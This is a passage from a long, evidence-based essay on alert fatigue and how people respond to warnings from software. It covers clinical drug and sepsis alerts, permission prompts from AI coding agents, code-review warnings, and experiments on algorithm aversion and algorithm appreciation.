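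Doctors can't plausibly differ that much in competence, so some of the spread must come from the alerts. One hospital may warn only of severe drug interactions and another of every interaction in a commercial database. Some must also come from the reviewers, who used different criteria. A panel that accepts "will monitor" as a good reason will approve many more overrides than one that requires evidence of the monitoring.

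There is little evidence on harm to patients. Only five of the studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review assessed what happened to patients. Five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review did so, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more injuries from drugs. So at least some inappropriate overrides harm patients, but the fraction is unknown.

One study suggests that doctors don't dismiss all alerts alike. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* covers 102,887 alerts in an academic emergency department, where doctors overrode 63.8% of them. They overrode 57.1% for the most seriously ill patients and 68.6% for the least ill, and the difference remained after adjustment for other factors. Senior doctors also overrode fewer alerts than residents (55.9% against 64.2%). Doctors who had stopped reading alerts would show neither pattern. Still,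 a gap of 11.5 percentage points is modest given how much more is at stake for the sickest patients.

### Too many alerts, or too many bad ones

The term "alert fatigue", which people use to explain high override rates, covers at least two problems. One is overload, in which more alerts arrive than a person has time or attention to judge. The other is learned distrust, in which a person has found that a kind of alert is usually wrong and has stopped taking it seriously. Removing half of a doctor's alerts at random would help an overloaded doctor respond better to the rest, but it would not help a distrustful doctor, because the remaining alerts would be wrong just as often.

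In real systems, researchers can rarely separate the effect of more alerts from the effect of a smaller share of true ones, because lowering the alert cutoff causes both. Even in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the aid prone to false alarms sounded 72 times and the perfect aid 40 times. Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that the extra interruptions may explain some of the harm.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) made the most direct attempt to test the explanations. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, who received about 1.27 million reminders (to give a vaccine, for instance) and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, a rate that could hardly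 fall further, so the reminder data are more informative.

For each extra reminder per visit, a clinician's likelihood of accepting any reminder was 30% lower. At that rate, a clinician who received three extra reminders per visit would be about a third as likely to accept one (0.7³). Two other results don't fit a simple overload explanation. The number of patients and visits a clinician had in a year made no difference, and clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect that some unmeasured feature of the patients explains the drug alert result. Unmeasured differences could also affect the 30% figure, because it compares clinicians who received many reminders with clinicians who received few, rather than the same clinician at different times. Those who received many may also have received less useful ones.

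Evidence on repeated reminders suggests that clinicians come to distrust them. About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Acceptance was 10% lower for each additional five percentage points of a clinician's reminders that were repeats. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode its repeats 87.9% of the time, compared with 51.9% if they had first accepted it. Much of this overriding is probably sound judgement, because a repeat about the same patient seldom brings new evidence, just as asking the same AI model twice adds little to the first answer. The danger is that clinicians will keep overriding a reminder after the patient's condition has changed.

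People may also simply get used to an alert, however accurate it is. Ancker and colleagues checked this with six newly introduced reminders and found that response peaked early and then fell for only one. That reminder was for flu vaccines, and it becomes less useful as the season goes on and patients get vaccinated elsewhere. But six reminders is a small sample, and in an earlier trial that they cite, doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The doctors may have grown used to those alerts, or they may have already approached the patients most likely to agree.

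The best evidence that volume alone does harm comes from outside hospitals. In a randomised trial by Baseman and colleagues, which Ancker and colleagues describe, clinicians received public health messages by email, fax or text. Each additional message per week reduced their odds of recalling a message's content by 41%. Because the trial assigned people to groups at random, differences between the recipients can't explain the result. But the trial measured recall, and a person can remember a warning without acting on it.

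The clearest evidence that distrust reduces response is still Bliss and colleagues' experiment, which varied the share of true alarms directly and found that response rose and fell with it. Records of kidney alerts are harder to interpret. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers 584 prescribers over three years. The 544 who triggered no more than twenty kidney alerts overrode 70% of them on average, while the 40 who triggered more overrode 90.5%. Twenty alerts in three years is only about one every two months, so overload from these alerts is an unlikely cause. The 40 prescribers might have learned to distrust the alerts. If so, their distrust was mostly misplaced, since most of the overrides that reviewers sampled were inappropriate. They might also have treated more patients with failing kidneys and believed, rightly or wrongly,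 that they knew better than the software.

Override rates can fall after a hospital removes irrelevant alerts even if staff respond to the remaining alerts just as they did before. Hospitals often report such falls as evidence that removing alerts restored attention. Ancker and colleagues cite one case in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. The same fall would occur if pharmacists overrode 93 of every 100 alerts and the hospital then removed 50 that they always overrode, leaving them to override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%. Removing useless alerts is worth doing because it saves time, but to show that it also restores attention, a hospital would have to compare responses to the *same* alerts before and after.

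Interviews suggest that doctors experience both overload and distrust. *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* (2025), a review of nine studies of general practitioners, found complaints about the number and accuracy of reminders, and some doctors said that short consultations left no time to deal with them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a clinician explained that people dismiss alerts that pop up when they open a chart because they opened it to do something else. Another participant said that staff there did not rely on the alerts at all, "so there's no fatigue involved". That is distrust without overload, which a survey that asked only about tiredness would have missed.

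Neither explanation accounts for everything. In Ancker and colleagues' study, nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, although both groups used the same software. The nurse practitioners' patients were somewhat less complex, but the gap remained after adjustment for patient complexity. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may follow guidelines more closely, or may defer to the software because they have had less training in pharmacology.

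The number of warnings seems to affect mainly whether people notice and remember them, while a record of false alarms affects whether people act on the warnings they notice. The director who receives two hundred minor flags a year gets about four short reports a week. A project team can read that many, so overload is unlikely to be the main danger. But if nearly every flag turns out to be false, the team will have learned by the end of the year to expect the next one to be false too. Sending fewer flags would not help much unless the remaining ones were more often right.

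### Measuring alert fatigue

Researchers have long blamed alert fatigue for override rates, but hardly anyone has measured it. Of the 22 systematic reviews that Ray and colleagues examined, only one gave an operational definition, meaning a rule for deciding whether fatigue is present. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in. But the number of alerts is only a suspected cause of fatigue, so any busy hospital would be counted as having fatigue even if its staff answered every alert perfectly.

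Override rates alone are also weak evidence of alert fatigue. Ray and colleagues point out that doctors who were tired of alerts in general would override all types at similar rates. Where the rates differ, as they did in Nanji and colleagues' outpatient study, doctors may instead be misjudging one kind of alert. The remedy would then be to explain the danger better. Cutting the number of alerts could make things worse by removing true ones.

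Ray and colleagues propose defining fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences such as seasonal workload. This definition is a clear improvement because it requires a change over time and counts a justified override as an appropriate response. They present it as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

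The share of appropriate responses can also hide inattention. In Park and colleagues' Seoul study, 92.4% of responses were appropriate, although doctors mishandled more than half of the 28 correct alerts. If the same doctors had overridden every alert without reading it, they would have been wrong about all 28 correct alerts but right about the other 354, and the share of appropriate responses would have risen slightly, to 92.7%.

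The solution is to calculate the rate separately for true and false alerts. In Seoul, the share of correct alerts that doctors handled properly would have fallen from 46% to zero, an obvious drop. But true alerts are scarce, and someone has to review the records to find them. A hospital with thousands of alerts can do this. At the rate calculated earlier, only three or four of the director's two hundred flags would be true, too few to detect a decline in response.

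The proposed measure also needs a baseline from before fatigue set in, which many hospitals lack because they have used prescribing alerts for years. Staff who distrusted a system from its first day would show no decline in response, although their patients would be no safer.

### Permission prompts from coding agents

Software developers now face a similar problem several times an hour. An AI coding agent, which writes and runs programs on a developer's computer, may ask for permission before deleting a file or installing a package. It often asks only because the command belongs to a listed type, without any sign that this particular command is dangerous. A developer who approves such a request is acting much like a doctor who clicks past an alert.

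Approval rates are easy to collect, but they are a poor measure of carelessness because they don't show which requests were dangerous. Suppose two developers each receive 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and each approves 950. The first refuses all ten dangerous requests and forty harmless ones. The second refuses fifty harmless requests and approves all ten dangerous ones, so the second developer's reviews do nothing for safety even though both developers have an approval rate of 95%.

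A very high approval rate can even be a good sign. If 1% of requests are dangerous, a developer who judged every request perfectly would approve 99% of them, and would look more careless than either of the two developers above. The rate is informative only if we know how many requests were dangerous. If there were 80, for example, a developer who refused 50 requests must have approved at least 30 dangerous ones. Refusals are also ambiguous, because a developer may refuse a safe command that is a clumsy way to do the job.

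An employer could test whether the prompts still work by slipping in a few harmless requests that look dangerous and counting how many the developer refuses. The same method would work for the director's team, whose three or four true flags a year are too few to learn from.

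## How delivery and assigned responsibility affect whether an alert is answered

The share of alerts that hospital staff answer varies widely. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021) note in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* that clinicians in earlier studies responded to between 6% and 45% of alerts from decision-support software. In their own study of five Johns Hopkins hospitals, clinicians answered 89% of the alerts from one machine-learning system. Part of the gap comes from differences in how often the alerts are right. The rest seems to depend on who receives an alert, when it arrives, what the recipient has to do about it and whether anyone is assigned to answer it.

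Most of the evidence concerns sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics save lives, but the first signs are easy to mistake for something else. Unlike the research director, a doctor who gets a sepsis alert can examine the patient within minutes and usually learns within days whether the alert was right.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

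Epic Systems, whose electronic records many US hospitals use, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the software uses data such as laboratory results and medication to give each patient a score from 0 to 100, and it triggers an alert when the score passes a cutoff. According to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), Epic reported in August 2025 that 731 hospitals were using a second version, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the first.

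The first version of the sepsis model used antibiotics as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a high score could just reflect the doctor's suspicion. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a test of the model on the records of 77,000 adults. The model looked accurate mainly when researchers included scores from after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, and an alert that late gives the doctor no new information.

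Delivery made the problem worse at two emergency departments in Houston, where a pop-up sepsis alert interrupted the doctor or nurse only when somebody opened the patient's chart. A patient whom everyone had overlooked, and who most needed a warning, could therefore pass the alert's cutoff without anyone knowing. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to these departments during 2023. Of the 5,433 patients with sepsis, 3,180 (59%) had no alert. Among the rest, half the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median lead time was zero minutes. A doctor who dismissed a late alert might have done no harm, because treatment was already under way.

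The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes an earlier validation of the first version of the sepsis prediction tool. That version flagged nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of those flagged had sepsis. The tool added little to what doctors had noticed for themselves. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reports that it detected only 7% of the cases in which sepsis had gone undertreated.

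The second version of the sepsis model is better. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, setting the cutoff in each so that it caught 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients then had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. Its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test.

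If every score above the cutoff produced an alert, staff would still get 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours. The cutoff that caught 60% of cases also ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's cutoff could get far more alerts, or miss far more cases, than it expected.

These validations measured the model's accuracy and timing, not how often staff acted on its alerts, so they can't show whether clinicians heed Epic's warnings more or less often than those of other systems.

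### How TREWS gets its answers

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) also uses vital signs, laboratory results and medical history, but not antibiotics. When it flags a patient, an icon appears in the clinician's patient list, without a pop-up or pager message. A doctor or another clinician who can prescribe opens the alert, sees the measurements behind it and the patient's treatment so far, and records whether the patient has sepsis. The clinician can also pause the alert until more information comes in. A nurse may look first and pass the alert on. Nobody has to respond, but the system directs the question of whether the patient has sepsis to clinicians who can prescribe.

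Henry and colleagues followed 469,419 hospital visits between April 2018 and March 2020. TREWS flagged 31,591 of them, and clinicians recorded an evaluation for 53% of the flagged visits within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. They confirmed sepsis for 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

The researchers later applied a standard set of criteria to the records to decide which patients really had sepsis.

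| Visits with sepsis by the later criteria | Number | Share of all sepsis visits |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9,805 | 100% |
| Flagged by TREWS | 8,033 | 82% |
| Flagged, and confirmed by a clinician | 5,388 | 55% |

Despite a good detector and an exceptionally high response rate, 45% of sepsis visits ended without a confirmed alert, though many of these patients will have received treatment anyway. Clinicians also confirmed 10,644 alerts, about half of which concerned patients who did not meet the sepsis criteria applied later. Some of those clinicians may have deferred to a false alarm, and others may have recognised sepsis that the criteria missed. Henry and colleagues could not measure whether the alerts led to unnecessary antibiotics.

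One likely reason for the high response rate is that the alerts were few and fairly accurate. About a quarter of flagged patients had sepsis by the later criteria. The 1,965 clinicians who answered any alerts evaluated about 14 flagged visits each over a period of up to two years. Each doctor in Seoul, by comparison, received a thousand or more medication alerts in less than a year.

Before switching TREWS on, the developers also met clinicians to explain how it worked, recruited local supporters and fitted the alert into existing routines. Afterwards they tracked how each unit was using it. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals. All of them preferred TREWS to the pop-up it had replaced, which one doctor called "irritating" because it kept returning after the doctor had ruled out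 sepsis.

The interviews also showed that doctors wanted to check an alert against the patient in front of them, so the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before it alerted anyone. That probably made the alerts easier to believe, but it also delayed them. A runaway reaction shows no signs before the pilot run, so the director's AI can't wait for one before warning. When asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, clinicians mentioned evidence from clinical trials, or the experience of dismissing an alert that turned out to be right.

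Clinicians in emergency departments were 22% more likely than others to answer an alert within three hours, as were clinicians who had recently answered another alert. Clinicians were less likely to answer when their unit had received many alerts in the previous day, and more likely to dismiss a true alert in the evening or at night. These findings come from observing ordinary practice, and the hospitals introduced the accurate model, the quiet icon and the training together, so nobody knows how often clinicians would have answered with only one of them.

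### Whether prompt answers save lives

A patient's first antibiotic order came a median of 1.85 hours sooner when a clinician confirmed a true sepsis alert within three hours than when the clinician dismissed the alert or left it unanswered. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that deaths were also less common, with a difference in mortality of 18.7%. The researchers call this an association because cases answered promptly may differ in other ways from those answered slowly. For instance, a patient whose alert went unanswered for hours may have had an overstretched care team, which would itself put the patient at risk.

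An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 200 patients with sepsis each trigger an alert. Half have typical symptoms and a 10% risk of dying, and half have a confusing mixture of illnesses and a 20% risk. Doctors promptly confirm 80 alerts in the first group and 50 in the second. If confirming an alert has no effect on survival, we would expect 18 deaths among the 130 patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed (13.8%) and 12 among the other 70 (17.1%). Mortality would still be 19% lower after prompt confirmation.

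The example is realistic in one respect, since Henry and colleagues found that clinicians were more likely to dismiss true alerts for patients who were severely ill or lacked the key symptoms. The mortality analysis adjusted for severity and for how patients presented, which would remove most of the difference in the example. It could not adjust for information missing from the records, such as how worried the doctor already was. Several of the researchers and Johns Hopkins also stood to earn money from TREWS through a company called Bayesian Health.

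Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so the comparison concerns the value of answering promptly. A hospital deciding whether to install TREWS needs a comparison with similar patients whom no system monitored. The benefit is plausible because earlier antibiotics help, but 18.7% is not a reliable estimate of it.

### Who receives the alert

Some hospitals send alerts to people other than the patient's doctor. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina and colleagues (2024) describe how the University of California, San Diego gave its COMPOSER sepsis alerts to emergency nurses. RWJBarnabas Health, a group of hospitals in New Jersey, notified its rapid response teams, the critical care specialists who go to patients in sudden decline. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports how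 often those teams then acted. Ochsner Health in Louisiana kept its alert in the patient record but redesigned it to include a checklist visible to the whole care team, according to *Alert to Action* (2023). In a study that Amusa and colleagues review, Duke University's hospitals gave ward nurses alerts from the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a simple points system that uses no AI.

| Alert | Recipient | Recorded response |
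|---|---|---|
| TREWS | Doctor or other prescriber | 89% evaluated |
| COMPOSER | Emergency nurse | About 55% passed on to a doctor |
| Epic Deterioration Index, RWJBarnabas | Rapid response team | Team activated in 37.5% of high-risk stays |
| Redesigned sepsis alert, Ochsner | Care team | 16.5% acted on |
| NEWS, Duke | Ward nurse | 14% not ignored |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems. For example, a nurse who examines a patient after a COMPOSER alert and decides not to call the doctor has answered the alert properly, but isn't counted in the 55%. Ochsner's alerts in general prompted action only 8.4% to 12.1% of the time, so the figure for its system is not as low as it looks.

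The low figure at Duke probably had more to do with the number of alerts than with nurses being the ones who received them. The system produced 175,357 alerts in a year, and some patients triggered more than a hundred in one day. COMPOSER also alerted nurses, but each received only about 1.65 alerts a month, and Amusa and colleagues report that nurses acknowledged nearly all of them promptly.

Boussina and colleagues chose nurses to receive the alert because nurses open charts constantly, while an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients at once and may not open a particular chart for some time. This choice addresses the weakness of the Houston pop-up.

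Duke tried another solution with Sepsis Watch, a later machine-learning system. Sendak and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, explain that a previous alert had left frontline staff too tired of alerts to be the right recipients. The hospital instead assigned the alerts to rapid response nurses, who watched a list of high-risk patients on a mobile dashboard. According to Amusa and colleagues, compliance with a three-hour treatment standard for sepsis doubled, though the hospital published no figures on how often the nurses responded. Dedicated staff can make sure somebody looks at every alert, but a hospital has to pay them, and it can't hire a new team for every disease a model can predict.

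The person who receives an alert also needs the authority to act on it. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* (Draeger, Fleischmann-Struzek and colleagues, 2025) reviews 50 studies of what health workers think delays sepsis care. Nurses described waiting for doctors to write orders and being unsure whom to call next. Staff suggestions included letting nurses start some procedures themselves and creating a trained team responsible for treatment from beginning to end. The review does not test these remedies, but in one surgical intensive care unit that Amusa and colleagues describe, an alert let nurses call a doctor, a pharmacist and the charge nurse to the bedside together, and the time to antibiotics fell from 4.2 hours to 1.6. That study was small and had no control group.

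Staff who are willing and authorized to act on an alert can still lack the capacity to do so. Duke also used an Epic model to predict which patients would soon return to hospital after discharge. Case managers discussed the flagged patients but could offer help to only about a quarter. Making the model more accurate would have helped few additional patients unless Duke had also hired more staff.

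The best method of delivery depends on how much time there is. Clinicians left 47% of TREWS icons unanswered for the first hour, which may be tolerable if the patient won't deteriorate until tomorrow. But *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) found that at a high-risk cutoff, the Epic Deterioration Index gave a median of only one hour's warning before a patient died or went to intensive care. An automatic page to a team then makes more sense than an icon. The director's warning is less urgent, because the hazard can't occur until somebody starts the pilot run. It needs a named person who must answer it before the run starts and who can postpone the run.

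### Whether answered alerts help patients

RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reported one of the largest benefits, in results published in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. The Epic Deterioration Index recalculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and the highest scores automatically alerted a rapid response team. Team activations rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of high-risk patients' stays. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) reports that the study covered 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals and that mortality among them fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. After adjustment for risk, the odds of death were 18% lower.

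The extra rapid response activations probably can't account for the whole drop in deaths. An 18% fall in the odds of death amounts to roughly three fewer deaths per 100 high-risk stays, while only about 12 more stays per 100 involved a rapid response team. To explain the whole drop, about one in four of the extra activations would have to have saved a life. The alerts may also have brought teams earlier to patients they would have seen anyway, or prompted ward staff to act without calling a team. But Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* describes a pilot at one hospital followed by an expansion to the other ten, with no random assignment, so other improvements over the same period may explain part of the drop.

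The Epic Deterioration Index is not a very good predictor. Edelson and colleagues compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays, setting the cutoffs so that each score was about equally sensitive. Only 6.3% of the Epic index's warnings were followed by death or intensive care within a day, compared with 9.5% for NEWS, which staff can work out by hand. Yet there was no clear reduction in deaths or transfers to intensive care among 85,322 patients at the Duke hospitals that used NEWS. At the academic hospital, the hazard ratio was 0.94, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.84 to 1.05. The Epic index had the better result despite being the weaker predictor, and its warnings went to a team whose job was to respond. This supports the case for assigned responsibility but doesn't prove it, because different hospitals, patients and study methods could also explain the difference.

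Stanford University Hospital provides firmer evidence on the same Epic index. Its alert went to the care team when a patient's score reached 65. Patients who score 64 and 66 are almost equally ill, but only a score of 66 triggers the alert, so comparing patients just above and just below the cutoff comes close to a randomised trial. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, describes this design, which researchers applied to 9,938 patients' records. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, the alert reduced the share of patients near the cutoff who needed a rapid response team, went to intensive care or had a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points. The confidence interval was wide, from 0.8 to 20.1 points, and the result applies only to patients with scores close to 65.

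Stanford counted a call to the rapid response team as a bad outcome that the alert should prevent, while RWJBarnabas counted one as evidence that staff were responding. Both choices are reasonable, since a call can mean that staff caught a problem early or that they let it become an emergency. At Mount Sinai in New York, patients whose teams received AI alerts were 43% more likely to have their care escalated. That increase alone would show only that the alerts made staff busier, but Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* reports that these patients were also less likely to die.

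Randomised trials are the best way to avoid the confounding that weakens the TREWS result. The CONCERN trial assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems to usual care or to an early warning system that analyses nurses' records, and covered about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in the units with the system and 0.95% in the units without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

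CONCERN may work because nurses check a patient more often, and write more about them, when something seems wrong. Like the first Epic Sepsis Model, it partly detects what a clinician already suspects. But the Houston pop-up often told doctors about problems they already suspected, whereas CONCERN can alert a doctor to a nurse's worry that the doctor doesn't yet share.

In a trial of 15,965 patients, software read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and alerted doctors to patients at high risk of dying. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports that 3.6% of patients in the alert group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% in the control group. Among patients with high-risk recordings, those in the alert group received more intensive care, and 0.2% died of heart problems, compared with 2.4% in the control group. This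 last difference is probably an overestimate. The confidence interval for the reduction runs from 44% to 99%, which suggests that the result depends on very few deaths.

Other trials found no clear benefit or measured only whether staff responded. Amusa and colleagues include a trial that introduced a digital early warning system to hospital wards in stages and found no change in deaths, intensive care admissions or length of stay. The Stanford researchers cite a review that found only one trial of early warning scores that randomised individual patients. That trial showed no significant difference in transfers to intensive care. Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues (2025) report in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* that a sepsis alert in an emergency department in Thailand raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour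 from 60% to 68%. This is good evidence that staff responded to the alert, but some of the additional patients may not have needed antibiotics, and others might have done equally well with a later dose.

After COMPOSER, a sepsis alert system, was introduced in San Diego, the death rate among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, a relative drop of 17%. Boussina and colleagues found that patients were more likely to get timely antibiotics when nurses had passed the alert to a doctor. The alerts could plausibly have reduced deaths by speeding up treatment, but the study compared 705 days before the change with 145 days after it, and hospitals often improve their sepsis care for other reasons.

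The CONCERN and electrocardiogram trials are the best evidence that alerts can save lives. Neither trial varied who received the alerts or how they were delivered while keeping the model the same, so the case for assigning responsibility for answering them depends on comparisons between hospitals that differ in many other ways.

### Warnings during code review

Software engineering offers a cleaner comparison of delivery methods. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes a program that looks for errors in code without running it. Facebook first gave programmers the program's warnings as a list, after they had finished with the code, and they fixed almost none of the errors. The company then moved the warnings into code review, when a colleague checks a change before it goes into use. Programmers fixed more than 70% of the errors reported there, although the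 analysis and its rate of false alarms were the same.

Distefano and colleagues give two reasons why programmers are more likely to act on a warning during code review than weeks later. During review they still remember the code, whereas later they have to stop other work and reconstruct what the code was meant to do. A warning during review also goes to the person who has just made the change, so it is clear who should deal with it. With a list of old errors, someone first has to find out who is responsible for each one.

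The two sets of warnings differed, since programmers have less reason to worry about an error in old code that has run for years without trouble. Fixing an error is a response to a warning, but some of the errors might never have harmed anyone. Even so, a rise from almost nothing to 70% is too large for these differences to explain easily.

The fix also takes less work during review, when nothing else depends on the new code yet. The director's AI reported the dangerous step shortly before the pilot run, when a redesign would take four months. If it had raised the problem while the chemists were still choosing between reactions, they might have avoided the step by picking a different reaction.

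## Whether people discount a warning because a machine issued it

Programmers at Facebook and clinicians at Johns Hopkins knew that their warnings came from software. The studies of those warnings did not compare them with the same warnings from a colleague, so they can't show whether the source made people more or less likely to respond. The research director might take the report of a runaway reaction more or less seriously if a process engineer had written it. To find out, an experimenter has to keep the advice the same and change only who supposedly gave it.

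### Weight of advice

In the standard experiment, a participant estimates something, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then sees some advice and gives a final estimate, often with a bonus for accuracy. Everyone sees the same advice, but the experimenter tells some participants that it came from a person and others that it came from an algorithm. Researchers then compare how far the two groups moved:

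weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose the director first puts the chance of an accident at 2%, the AI puts it at 10%, and the director settles on 4%. The weight of advice is (4 − 2) / (10 − 2), or 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean the director ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 would mean the director adopted its estimate.

Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight because an algorithm produced it, even when it is at least as good as human advice. Algorithm appreciation means giving it more weight for the same reason. People underweight advice from almost everyone. According to *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), they typically move 30–35% of the way towards another person's advice, although they would be more accurate on average if they moved halfway towards a randomly chosen peer's. The director's weight of 0.25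 is not evidence of aversion or appreciation, because the director might have given an engineer the same weight. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on choosing pension investments, gave AI advice to every participant, so it does not directly test for algorithm aversion, as the paper acknowledges.

For rare hazards, the weight also depends on whether it is calculated from probabilities or from log odds. The director's move from 2% to 4% roughly doubled the estimated odds of an accident, while a move to 10% would have multiplied them by about 5.4. The weight is therefore 0.42 in log odds, compared with 0.25 in probabilities.

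A change in belief may not change the decision either. With the costs assumed earlier and no test available, the redesign is worthwhile only if the probability is above about 5.7%. A director whose estimate rises from 2% to 4% would therefore still proceed, and would choose the redesign only if they gave the warning a weight above 0.46.

### Early experiments on aversion and appreciation

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its first study, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and used application data to predict how well past students had done. Before the main task, each participant saw the results of 15 of their own forecasts, 15 forecasts by a statistical model, both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students would determine their bonus.

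The model was the better choice in all five studies. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when they forecast students' success, and 90–97% larger when they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. The 741 participants who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 610 of them had seen it outperform the human.

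It was reasonable for participants to lose some confidence in the model, because its forecasts of students' success were off by about 23 percentiles on average and many participants had probably expected better. But their own forecasts were off by about 27 percentiles, and seeing those errors did not consistently lower their confidence in themselves. In the first study, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 on average, while people who had seen the model's forecasts rated it at 2.49. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. The effect also appeared when participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so it can't come entirely from pride in one's own judgement.

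Three years later, the same researchers found a way to reduce the aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked 288 people to predict students' scores on a mathematics test, and told them that a model's predictions were wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of the participants who had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles. Those who could adjust the predictions changed them by 4.7 percentiles on average, and forecast more accurately than those who faced the all-or-nothing choice. In a later study, a much tighter limit on the changes worked about as well.

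Letting people adjust an AI's estimate is riskier when the estimate is a hazard warning, because a small change can reverse the decision. If the AI put the chance of an accident at 6.2% and the director lowered it by one percentage point, the estimate would fall below the 5.7% at which the redesign becomes worthwhile. It would be safer to let the director's team change an assumption in the calculation, such as the cooling rate, and see how the estimate changes, but the experiments did not test that kind of control.

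Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and found a modest average benefit of 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm had the largest benefit, 0.55 standard deviations. Among these changes, they recommend further tests of telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and of describing the task in more objective terms. Reducing aversion to a warning system is an improvement only if people don't also become more willing to follow false warnings.

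Logg and colleagues then reported that people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the same advice of 163 pounds (he weighed 164) and guessed again. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when the label attributed it to an algorithm, and 30% when it attributed it to other people. Someone who first guessed 180 pounds would therefore end at about 172 with the algorithm's advice and 175 with the human advice. People also relied more on an algorithm's advice when they forecast the popularity of songs, and even when they predicted whom a stranger would find attractive. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment, the researchers on average expected people to rely less on the algorithm.

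The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 studies who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were indifferent. Their own participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. People may view an algorithm favorably at first and turn against it once they see it err.

Appreciation was weaker when the algorithm competed with the participant's own judgement. When participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus, 88% chose the algorithm's over another participant's, and 66% chose it over their own. Appreciation disappeared among 70 US national security professionals who made forecasts as part of their jobs. They gave little weight to advice from any source, and after advice from an algorithm, they forecast less accurately than ordinary people given the same advice. The professionals seem to have resisted advice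 in general rather than disliked machines, though the two samples differed in much besides expertise (67 of the 70 professionals were men, for example).

In a further experiment by Logg and colleagues, participants gave an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's but underused it by a wider margin. Those told that an algorithm had combined 314 people's estimates gave the advice a weight of 0.34, when it deserved close to 1, and those told that it came from one person gave it 0.24, when it deserved about 0.5.

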